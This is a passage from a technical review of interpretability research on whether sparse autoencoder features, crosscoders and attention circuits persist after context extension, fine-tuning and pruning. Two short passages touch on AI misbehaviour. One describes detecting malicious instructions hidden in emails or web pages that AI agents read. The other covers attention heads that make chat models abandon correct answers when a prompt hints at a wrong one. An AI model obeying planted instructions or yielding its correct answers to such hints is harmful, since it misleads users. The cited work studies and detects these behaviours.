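Reconstruction gets harder later in a text, even within the training length. Lieberum and colleagues measured SAE error at each position in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error started close to zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it was nearly flat after 100 tokens, while for hidden states it levelled off more gradually. For MLP outputs, it peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly. The researchers suggest that attention has more context to use as the text grows, whereas MLPs mostly process local patterns.

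Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs on only 64 tokens of context, also found later tokens harder to reconstruct. They suspect that later hidden states contain more features. A fair length test should therefore compare late positions with positions a few hundred tokens in, because including the easy early tokens in the average makes later ones look worse by comparison.

Some features also track position. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the most frequently active feature activates more strongly later in the context, and the second most frequent activates more strongly earlier. At position 5,000, such a feature could take values far outside the range in the SAE's training data. This may be less of a problem in models that use RoPE.

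The first token needs a separate check. In most layers of GPT-2 small, its hidden state has a norm more than ten times that of other tokens. The SAE reconstructs it with unusually low relative error, but in those layers, replacing it with the reconstruction harms predictions more than doing so at other positions. Gao and colleagues think this large vector mainly acts as an attention sink for later tokens.

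Llama Scope and Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al.) both excluded the start-of-text token from SAE training, and Gemma Scope also excluded it from its main evaluations. Context extension might well change the attention sink, and a transfer test that also excludes the token could miss that change.

### Changed weights at the same length

Most evidence on whether SAEs still work after a model's weights change comes from chat models, which developers make by fine-tuning a base model on conversations. Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then reconstructed its hidden states with SAEs trained on the base model and, as a control, with SAEs trained on the chat model. The base SAEs added almost as little loss as the chat SAEs.

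The base SAEs looked worse on unexplained variance. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, but also adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. The base SAEs would miss these features, but missing them would add very little loss. The same could happen with context extension if a new feature matters only for retrieving distant facts.

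Added loss is also hard to compare across different kinds of text. A layer 15 SAE from He and colleagues added 0.162 to the base model's loss on ordinary text but only 0.090 to the chat model's loss on conversations. They point out that predictions on conversations may just be less sensitive to the SAE's errors, so the smaller increase doesn't mean the SAE suits the chat model better.

*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) avoided this problem by using the same 409,000 tokens of web text for both models. A Gemma Scope SAE added 0.863 nats of loss to the base version of Gemma-2-2B and 0.886 to the chat version.

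The difference of 0.023 is small, so the SAE works about as well on the extended model as on the original. But it didn't work very well on the original. An added loss of 0.863 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token to 42% of its previous value. The reconstruction is missing a lot that the model uses, which could include a circuit's signal. In that case, the close match between the two losses would be no evidence about the circuit.

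Base SAEs don't transfer to every chat model either. They failed on the original Gemma 2B, whose fine-tuning had changed the weights unusually much.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies published Gemma SAEs to models that have been pruned, meaning that some of their weights were set to zero to save compute. It covers two pruning methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda's criterion combines the size of each weight with the size of the inputs it multiplies.

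| Model | Weights removed | Unexplained variance | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 0.283 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, magnitude | 0.369 | 52.9 |

How well an SAE transfers depends on which weights change as well as how many. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* describes 0.024 as barely above the original 0.011. Both values are low in absolute terms, but the first is more than double the second.

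The third row is the most useful warning for context extension. The SAE still explained 92% of the variance, but with 60% fewer active features per token. Anyone who checked only reconstruction quality would conclude that the SAE still worked well, even though many of its features had stopped activating.

None of these tests changes the model's position encoding, and chat fine-tuning usually involves far fewer tokens than context extension. A brief literature search found no study that ran a base checkpoint's SAEs on its context-extended version, though one may exist.

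Dong and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.95, which gives a rough idea of what such a study might find. At that similarity, the squared difference between two vectors of equal length is about 10% of their squared length. If the difference lies along directions the SAE already has, the SAE could represent most of it by changing how active its features are. If not, the whole 10% could become reconstruction error, which would be a large increase for the Gemma 3 SAE and a moderate one for the Gemma 2 SAE.

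### Whether a feature keeps its meaning

Like the drift measures, these averages can hide the failure of one circuit. If the circuit's signal makes up 0.1% of the variance in the hidden states, losing it completely raises unexplained variance by only 0.001. If the circuit matters at one token in a thousand, and losing its signal raises the loss there by 2 nats, the average added loss rises by only 0.002 nats.

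A feature can also change its meaning without affecting reconstruction. Suppose a direction marks the second mention of a name in the base checkpoint but any repeated word in the extended one. The SAE can reconstruct both sets of hidden states equally well because it only has to represent the direction, regardless of what activates it. The feature's old label would then be wrong, and so would any circuit diagram that relied on it.

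Testing this requires checking the circuit's features individually, on the same short texts in both checkpoints:

1. Compare when the feature is active. If it is active at 100 tokens in the base checkpoint and 95 in the extended one, and 90 of these are the same, the Jaccard index is 90/105, or 0.86. How active it is at each shared token should match too.
2. Use the label written for the base checkpoint to predict when the feature will be active in the extended one.
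3. Subtract the feature's contribution from the real hidden state and compare how the output scores change in each checkpoint. Starting from the real hidden state, rather than the SAE's reconstruction, keeps the SAE's own errors out of the result.

The second check depends on how accurate the label is. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every active case, so it can score well on a test that gives little weight to false alarms. The label would also still seem to fit if the feature became active at every "stop" after extension. The test texts therefore need near misses, such as "stop" without a negative before it.

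They should also include weak activations. He and colleagues labelled features from the 20 texts that activated them most strongly, and acknowledge that this may miss how a feature behaves when it is less active. About 10% of the features they examined had no discernible pattern, so the second check would not work for those.

The third check matters most for a circuit claim because it tests what the model does with the feature. Gao and colleagues remove features one at a time and record the effect on the model's output scores over the next 16 tokens, but only within a single model. Running the same procedure on both checkpoints would show whether later layers still respond to the feature the same way.

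### Information spread over many tokens

Even an SAE that passes all these checks may miss some of what a long-context model does. The SAE processes each token's hidden state separately, so it doesn't directly show what information the model maintains over a long passage.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) trains an SAE on the average hidden state over a whole conversation turn. Averaging smooths out differences between tokens and keeps what they share, such as topic or tone. In one example, a chatbot gives a wrong answer to a number puzzle. The averaged SAE has an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles, whereas the ordinary SAE's features cover only digits and numerical reasoning.

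Similar gaps appeared in much longer texts. For a computer graphics paper of 30,023 tokens, the ordinary SAE's list of features included none for computer graphics. But each list contained only the 128 features with the highest total activation, so a relevant feature may have been active but ranked too low to appear.

Averaging also loses detail. A language model judged the averaged SAE's list of features to be the more complete description of a text in 88% of comparisons. But when it had to pick the right text out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% of the time with an ordinary SAE's. Circuits often depend on details like which of two names occurred twice, so an averaged SAE can supplement an ordinary one but not replace it.

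A researcher also cannot simply feed averages into the base checkpoint's existing SAE. When Der and colleagues tried this with their ordinary SAE, its relative squared error was 0.355, compared with 0.097 for the SAE trained on averages.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the token-level detail and add a memory. They first showed that, after an ordinary SAE feature activates, later hidden states stay closer to its direction for a while. The effect lasted longer in real documents than in texts assembled from unrelated sentences, so it depends partly on the wider context. They then gave each feature j a running state:

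h_j(t) = λ_j · h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) · a_j(t)

Here a_j(t) is the feature's new activation at token t, and λ_j is a learned number that sets how slowly the state fades. The state fades by half in about 7 tokens when λ_j = 0.9, and in about 690 tokens when λ_j = 0.999, the highest value allowed.

Luo and colleagues tested these features on records of AI agents, some of which contained a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page. They ran Gemma-2-2B on the records and used a simple classifier to detect from the model's features whether such an instruction had appeared. Ordinary SAE features worked well right after the suspicious passage, but accuracy fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens. The slowest-fading features kept a clearer signal.

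Part of that signal comes from the SAE's own memory, which would preserve a trace of the instruction for some time even if the model had lost it. This could make the checkpoints from before and after context extension look more alike than they are. Comparing only the new activations, a_j(t), would avoid the problem. The SAEs were also trained on sequences of 256 tokens, so it is unknown whether their slow features can track information over the thousands of tokens that context extension adds.

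## Training a crosscoder on both checkpoints

Training one crosscoder on both checkpoints gives a single list of features, some of which may exist only in the extended checkpoint. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to compare layers or whole models.

### One code, two decoders

Both checkpoints read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes the hidden state from the same layer of each checkpoint, a_base and a_ext, and computes

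f = σ(W_enc,base · a_base + W_enc,ext · a_ext + b_enc)

â_base = W_dec,base · f + b_base

â_ext = W_dec,ext · f + b_ext

The first line combines the two hidden states into a single set of feature activations. The other two lines reconstruct each checkpoint's hidden state from that set. Feature i therefore has one activation, f_i, but two decoder vectors, d_i,base and d_i,ext, which are the directions it adds to the base and extended reconstructions, respectively.

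Training minimises

loss = ‖a_base − â_base‖² + ‖a_ext − â_ext‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i · (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,ext‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active feature in proportion to the lengths of its decoder vectors and is weighted by λ. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct the base checkpoint's hidden states, shrinking its base vector to zero lowers the penalty without increasing the reconstruction error. The lengths of the two vectors should therefore show which checkpoint uses the feature.

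This depends on adding the two lengths separately. A feature with two vectors of length 1 then adds 2 to the penalty per unit of activation. If the penalty treated the pair as one long vector, the feature would add only √2, or about 1.41, which would favor sharing. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this version doesn't produce features exclusive to one model.

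### Comparing the decoder vectors

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, turn the two lengths into a score between 0 and 1. For a base and an extended checkpoint, it would be

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_ext‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_ext‖, ‖d_base‖))

With their cut-offs, a feature below 0.1 belongs to the base checkpoint, one between 0.4 and 0.6 is shared, and one above 0.9 belongs to the extended checkpoint. Here are three invented features in a model where each hidden state has only two numbers.

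| Feature | Base vector | Extended vector | Lengths | Δ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0.1) | (0, 2) | 0.1 and 2 | 0.975 | 1 |
| C | (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Feature A is shared, and feature B is specific to the extended checkpoint. Feature C counts as shared by the length of its decoder vectors, but its direction has changed completely between checkpoints. Later layers that still read the old direction would no longer receive feature C's signal.

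Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own, together about 0.9% of the total. Almost all the shared features pointed in the same direction in both models, but a few thousand, like feature C, had directions with a low or negative correlation. The researchers suspect the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate this in depth.

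Features like C are more common when the two models are less similar. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models with different architectures, each trained from scratch. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. A study of context extension therefore needs to compare the directions of the decoder vectors as well as their lengths. If extension has harmlessly rotated the hidden states, cosine similarity will drop for most features, so an individual feature is suspicious only if it has rotated differently from the rest.

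### Shared features that look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can also produce the opposite error, making a feature present in both models look exclusive to one. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this can happen.

The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and should contribute 1.0 to the extended checkpoint's hidden state but only 0.1 to the base checkpoint's. For a contribution of size s, training minimises (s − d)² + λd over the decoder length d, which gives d = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.3, the extended vector has a length of 0.85 and the base vector has a length of zero. Δ is then exactly 1, although the base checkpoint has the feature too. Context extension could easily create such cases by strengthening a weak feature.

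The second is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two exclusive features, one per model, when it could have used one shared feature. The penalty is the same either way because it adds the same two lengths. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose two features pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect both errors, they take a feature that supposedly belongs to the chat model and find the multiple of it, β, that best fits each model's hidden states:

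β = the value that minimises Σ_x ‖β · f(x) · d_chat − a(x)‖²

The ratio β_base/β_chat is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if the base model has it just as strongly. The same test detects decoupling when run on the base model's reconstruction alone, and shrinkage when run on the reconstruction error.

Minder and colleagues applied this to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test. They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on length and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, about 100 per token. Representing a concept twice now uses two of those activations, and no penalty pushes short vectors to zero. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed.

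They also tested how much the chat-only features affected predictions. They added the features to the base model's hidden states, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap in the BatchTopK crosscoder, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, ranking by Δ did not identify the features that closed more of the gap.

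Using all the features of the better crosscoder closed 78% of the gap at the start of a response but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's hidden states that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than its features did. Because a crosscoder can miss this much, finding no features exclusive to one checkpoint is weak evidence that the two checkpoints work the same way.

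Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found another problem with exclusive features, which were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated content. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, so when the crosscoder has too few features to represent everything, an exclusive feature has to cover more to reduce the total error as much. They therefore set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared, with a penalty 10% to 20% of the usual size. The remaining exclusive features then became easier to interpret.

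Minder and colleagues ran an experiment with synthetic data that is especially relevant to context extension. They gave two simulated models the same features but made some of them active at different times in each. The crosscoder represented those features as exclusive to each model, with matching sets in both. Similarly, a head in the extended checkpoint might find matches further back, making an old feature active at more tokens. The crosscoder might then show one feature disappearing and another appearing, when only the timing had changed. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one with a shifted activation pattern.

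### Following features through pretraining

The closest existing work compares checkpoints from the same pretraining run. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models of about 1 billion parameters. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and was trained on middle-layer hidden states from 400 million tokens. Training on a pair took about six hours on one GPU, so compute is not a major obstacle at this scale.

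They wanted to know which features help a model make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the farmer is". For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would hurt the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint. They call this the indirect effect, IE, and compare two checkpoints with the ratio

RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A value near 0 means the feature matters only at the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it matters only at the later one. To check the ratio, they ablated each task's ten most important features one at a time and recorded which checkpoint each ablation harmed more. The table shows how well these results correlated with the relative decoder lengths and with RelIE, averaged over four tasks. It also shows the crosscoder's added loss at each checkpoint.

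| Checkpoints (training tokens) | Correlation, decoder lengths | Correlation, RelIE | Added loss, earlier | Added loss, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 128 million and 1 billion | 0.710 | 0.957 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Pythia, 1 and 4 billion | 0.870 | 0.937 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 4 and 286 billion | 0.781 | 0.942 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| OLMo, 2 and 4 billion | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| OLMo, 4 and 33 billion | 0.941 | 0.915 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
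| OLMo, 33 and 3,048 billion | 0.797 | 0.932 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

RelIE did better in five of the six comparisons, partly because it estimates the effect of the same ablation used to check it. Decoder lengths did fairly well on their own, so they are a reasonable first filter, but like retrieval scores, they can't replace an ablation.

RelIE uses absolute values, so a feature that helps the first checkpoint by 1 and harms the second by 1 scores 0.5, the same as a feature that helps both equally. This matters for circuits because a feature whose effect reversed would look stable. Reporting both effects with their signs would avoid this problem.

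The added loss was also highest for the most heavily trained checkpoints. With 0.48 nats of added loss, the reconstruction cuts the typical probability of the correct token to 62% of its normal value. Any comparison based on these features leaves out whatever caused the added loss.

Bayazit and colleagues found that Pythia's features kept changing between 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, although its accuracy on the agreement tasks had levelled off. For example, some features that detect nouns formed from verbs mattered mainly at the last checkpoint. Steady short-text scores after context extension would therefore not show that the model still uses the same features. But context extension should change far fewer features, because it comes late and usually adds only a small share of training, whereas Pythia's training tokens increased about 70-fold over that period.

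Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, covered more checkpoints, 32 from each of two Pythia models, and examined features more closely related to attention circuits. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that depend on the previous token appeared between about 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, while features for continuing a repeated sequence mostly appeared between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. This order makes sense because the heads that continue repeated sequences rely on previous-token heads.

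In the smaller model, Ge and colleagues ablated features on three tasks, including the indirect-object task. Removing a few tens of features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens recovered it. Most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints after forming, but their directions kept gradually rotating. An SAE with one fixed direction per feature would fit such a feature less and less well, while a crosscoder can follow the rotation.

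Neither study tests a circuit. Each examines one layer, and Bayazit and colleagues leave extending the analysis from features to circuits for future work.

### Reserving features for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) changed the crosscoder to make features exclusive to one model easier to find. In a standard crosscoder comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had, on average, 11% of their total decoder length in Qwen. Their dedicated feature crosscoder reserves some features for each model and fixes those features' decoder vectors for the other model at zero. In the main experiments, they reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model.

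On synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they want a screening tool for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false positive. Someone testing whether a circuit survived has more reason to worry about false positives.

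Their causal checks would be useful in either case. They trained a separate linear map between the two models and used it to translate an exclusive feature's vector into the other model's space. They then steered both models by adding the original vector to one's hidden states and the translated vector to the other's, and had a language model rate how similarly the two behaved. If the translated vector has the same effect, the feature is probably not exclusive.

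One Qwen feature, which controls how closely answers follow Chinese Communist Party positions, passed this check. Across 30 prompts, steering it changed Qwen's answers strongly but hardly changed Llama's. It also appeared in all three training runs with different random seeds, while a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in two of the three. Most features marked as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

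The dedicated version may be a poor choice for context extension because it reserves 6,554 features for each model, even though two checkpoints of one model may have very few differences. In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", which resemble the matching exclusive sets that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe.

### Across a context extension

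Three literature searches found no crosscoder trained on checkpoints from before and after context extension, though one may exist. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to follow features as a model learns a series of tasks. That setup is similar but doesn't involve a change of position encoding.

Suitable models exist. *Instella* extended a 4,000-token chat model in two stages, and the 64,000-token checkpoint between them would be simpler to compare with the original than the final checkpoint. Wertheimer and colleagues used YaRN to extend a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 128,000, with 5,000 training steps each time. Three such checkpoints would suit the triplet design of Bayazit and colleagues.

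The usual training texts are too short. *fmxcoders* (2026) trains crosscoders on sequences of 128 tokens, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cuts its texts to the same length. In the earlier example, the RoPE base of a 128-dimensional head rises from 10,000 to 500,000. For pair 48 of that head, the old and new rotations differ by at most 0.12 radians (about seven degrees) across 128 tokens, but by up to 3.9 radians (more than half a turn) across 4,096 tokens. Training on 128-token texts would therefore hardly expose the crosscoder to the main effect of the new base on heads that match distant content. The texts should fill the base checkpoint's window, with hidden states sampled from every part of it.

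Past the base checkpoint's context window, the paired hidden states can't be compared fairly. Suppose both checkpoints have a feature for "this name occurred earlier", and it activates in both when the earlier mention is 3,000 tokens back. At 30,000 tokens, the base checkpoint's attention has broken down and the feature stays off. In a crosscoder trained on such texts, the feature would be active for only one checkpoint and could be classified as new, even though extension had only made it work at a greater distance. The crosscoder would also use features to reconstruct the base checkpoint's broken hidden states, and those would look like features that extension had removed.

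Keeping every text inside the old window avoids this but misses any feature that becomes active only at long range. A second crosscoder, trained only on the extended checkpoint, could find some of these features by pairing the hidden states for a passage read by itself with those for the same passage after 30,000 tokens of filler. The extended checkpoint works in both conditions, so the differences would come from length. They still wouldn't show whether the base checkpoint had the same features.

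Three controls would make the results easier to interpret:

- The base checkpoint with the new positions and no further training, as a third member of the crosscoder, to separate the effects of rotation and training.
- Two checkpoints saved close together just before extension. Exclusive features found between them would show roughly how many false positives to expect.
- Several random seeds. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trains each crosscoder three times and treats two features as the same if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7.

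The attention sink needs a separate check here too. Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded hidden states with more than twice the typical norm from the training loss, which particularly affected the first token in Qwen.

### What a crosscoder finds and what ablation finds

A crosscoder trained on hidden states captures what information is present after a layer, but not which head put it there. Suppose head 3 copies the name "Mary" in the base checkpoint, and head 9 in the same layer does so after extension. The hidden state after that layer could be identical in both checkpoints. The crosscoder would then learn a shared feature with aligned vectors, even though head 3 no longer copies the name. Ablating head 3 in both checkpoints would reveal the change.

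| What extension did | Crosscoder on hidden states | Ablating the original heads in both checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Another head in the layer took over the job | No difference | Less damage after extension |
| Later layers stopped using the circuit's signal | No difference at this layer | Less damage after extension |
| The model added a signal outside the circuit | A feature specific to the extended checkpoint | Often no difference |
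| The hidden states rotated harmlessly | Shared features with changed directions | No difference |

Ablation is therefore the better way to test an existing claim about a circuit. A crosscoder is more useful for finding changes that nobody thought to look for, such as a new feature that feeds into the old circuit.

Training the crosscoder on the outputs of individual heads would narrow the gap. If the copying moved from head 3 to head 9, a crosscoder on head 3's output would show a feature specific to the base checkpoint. It still wouldn't record where either head attends, because attention to two different tokens can produce the same output. Lindsey and colleagues similarly note that a crosscoder variant that predicts later layers from earlier ones can't capture the computation attention layers perform.

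## What other kinds of further training do to circuits

Nearly all the direct evidence about context extension concerns attention-head scores and overall drift. Its effects on whole circuits have to be inferred from studies of other kinds of further training, such as fine-tuning on arithmetic or the last stage of ordinary pretraining. These studies keep the position encoding fixed, so they can only show how circuits respond to weight changes.

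### Circuits that kept working

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether a circuit from Llama-7B still works in models fine-tuned from it. They described the contents of seven boxes, with phrases like "The apple is in box F", and had the model complete "Box F contains the". They found 72 attention heads that do this as well as the whole model. Some heads locate the queried box in the description and pass its position to heads at the last token, which attend to the right object.

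The researchers then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned models, with every other head mean-ablated and the MLPs left intact. Two were fine-tuned on arithmetic, one of them with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives accuracy on the box task, where guessing scores 0.14.

| Model | Further training | Whole model | The 72 heads | Faithfulness |
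|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The old circuit clearly still works, since random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. It even improved, but in Goat-7B it gained only 7 points while the full model gained 16, so more than half of the improvement depends on other heads. A new search on the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contain the original 72.

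The original heads still reproduce nearly 90% of the model's performance. But the Jaccard index between a list of 72 heads and a list of 175 can't exceed 0.41, so someone who compared only the lists would think most of the circuit had changed.

As in context extension, the training data (here, arithmetic) was unrelated to the task under test. But the arithmetic training didn't change the RoPE rotations. Since this circuit works by passing on positions, a new RoPE base might affect it more than the arithmetic training did.

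Ordinary pretraining is closer to extension in objective and scale. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name mover head took on that role after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost it at 30 billion. Another head, which continues sequences such as days of the week, lost that behaviour near the end of training while a different head gained it. The model's task scores hardly changed despite these changes in its heads.

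Tigges and colleagues also checked whether the method of solving the indirect-object task changed during training. They identified the steps of the final circuit and measured how much each step mattered at earlier checkpoints. For instance, they ablated the heads that steer the name movers and calculated the damage as a share of the damage from ablating every head that could influence the name movers. Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed stable and were generally above 50%.

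At each checkpoint, though, they selected the heads again by behaviour and effect, so the result shows only that a new search finds heads doing the same jobs, not that the heads themselves stay the same. A claim about the algorithm would have held throughout, but one that identified that specific name mover would have been wrong from 30 billion tokens on.

The head kept its role for about 26 billion tokens, and many extension runs last at least that long. But that was early in the training of a very small model, and larger models had more stable circuits. Even so, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name changed significantly late in training. Tigges and colleagues warn that their tasks are simple and their models all come from one family.

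### What later work adds about persistence

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) finds that two kinds of attention heads, previous-token heads and induction heads (which continue a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text), form within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in three models with about a billion active parameters. By the time a developer extends such a model's context, these heads have already been through almost all of pretraining, which is some reason to expect them to last.

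*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the neurons that Pythia models use to make verbs agree with their subjects. The sets generally shrank during training, and each later set was largely a subset of the one before. Fine-tuning on arithmetic, by contrast, made the entity-tracking circuit grow. In both cases one circuit mostly contains the other, which a plain overlap score would not show.

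A circuit can also keep its parts while its influence on the output changes. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied heads that make a model abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In three chat models, patching eight heads undid 69% to 92% of these switches, compared with at most 8% for random heads. Copying the base model's query and output weights into the eight heads hardly changed the behaviour, so it did not come from post-training changes to those weights.

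Reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training, made hints more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues then swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after this stage. For hints such as "I think the answer is B", the swap moved the hint's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Most of the change came from where those layers attended, which a list of the circuit's heads would not show.

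Their work also shows that comparing two models on prompts only one of them can handle can be misleading. In chat format, post-training seemed to make four of six models more suggestible. But four of the base models could barely answer questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. With plain text, which both versions can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four models that had shown it. Testing a base checkpoint past its context window could mislead in the same way.

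### Circuits that changed

Fine-tuning looks more disruptive to circuits when the model starts out unable to do the task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem that it initially did badly on. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to search for a circuit. This method uses gradients to estimate how much patching each edge (a connection between two components) would change the output. They kept the top 5% of edges.

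Most of the circuit's nodes (its heads and MLPs) stayed the same. In three tasks, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The changes shrank from one checkpoint to the next, as they did in the Hunyuan-A13B extension run.

Some of the gap between edge and node stability arises because edges can change while the nodes stay the same. If a circuit has the edges A→B and C→D before training and A→D and C→B afterwards, all four nodes remain but neither original edge does. Edge lists will therefore tend to look less stable than node lists after any kind of training.

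Wang and colleagues say their results differ from earlier work because the older studies chose tasks the original model already did well. This is a reasonable explanation. Their faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit matches the whole model's output, so a circuit can be faithful to a model that gets the sums wrong. In their study, comparing the circuits before and after training therefore means comparing a mostly failing process with a working one.

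The older studies are a better guide to what context extension does to circuits on short prompts, where the base checkpoint usually succeeds already. For prompts longer than the original context window, the mathematics results are more relevant, because extension has to make the model succeed at a task it was failing.

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, studied continued pretraining on up-to-date versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages. For the circuit analysis, they used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and one prompt template, "The name of the current head of state of {} is", filled in with different countries. At each of ten epochs (passes through the data), they used EAP-IG to find the 50,000 most important edges.

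The overlap with the original circuit dropped sharply in the first epoch and kept falling. Mousavi and colleagues say that training immediately replaced most of the edges. Since the edge lists are the same length, that implies a Jaccard index below a third.

They conclude that training keeps changing the paths the model uses to recall facts. But they also ran the original circuit at later epochs and report that it performed best near the end of training. The score is lenient, since it counts an answer as right if it is among the model's top ten predictions. Still, the old edges continued to work after other edges ranked above them.

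Like context extension, the training used next-token prediction on plain documents, but its samples were at most 2,048 tokens long. It also updated only the query and value matrices, through LoRA, and repeated a small set of documents ten times. The documents included new versions of the facts that the circuit recalls, so this training is close to a worst case for the circuit's stability.

Neither study shows how much overlap to expect when little has changed, but *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides a baseline. It covers anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions shared 64% to 66% of their top edges. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared 66% to 71%. Instruction tuning therefore changed the top edges only slightly more than switching between low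 and high anchors did.

### How much a circuit's necessity can change

Overlap can't show whether the model still depends on a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures this directly and provides the strongest warning against assuming that a circuit survives late training. Its main experiments cover six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters.

For each of 1,000 prompts, they ranked the model's attention heads and MLPs by estimated importance and kept the top 10%. Call this list Cᵢ. The task's circuit S consists of the components that appear in at least half of the lists. They then measured consistency, necessity and specificity:

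reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

necessity = (accuracy with a random set ablated − accuracy with S ablated) / normal accuracy

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits

Suppose a model normally gets every prompt right. Ablating the circuit leaves 20% accuracy, and ablating a random set of the same size leaves 80%, so necessity is 0.6. If ablating the circuits for other tasks leaves 25% on average, accuracy drops by 75 points instead of 80, and the specificity gap is 5 points. The circuit is necessary for the task, but only slightly more so than the other tasks' circuits.

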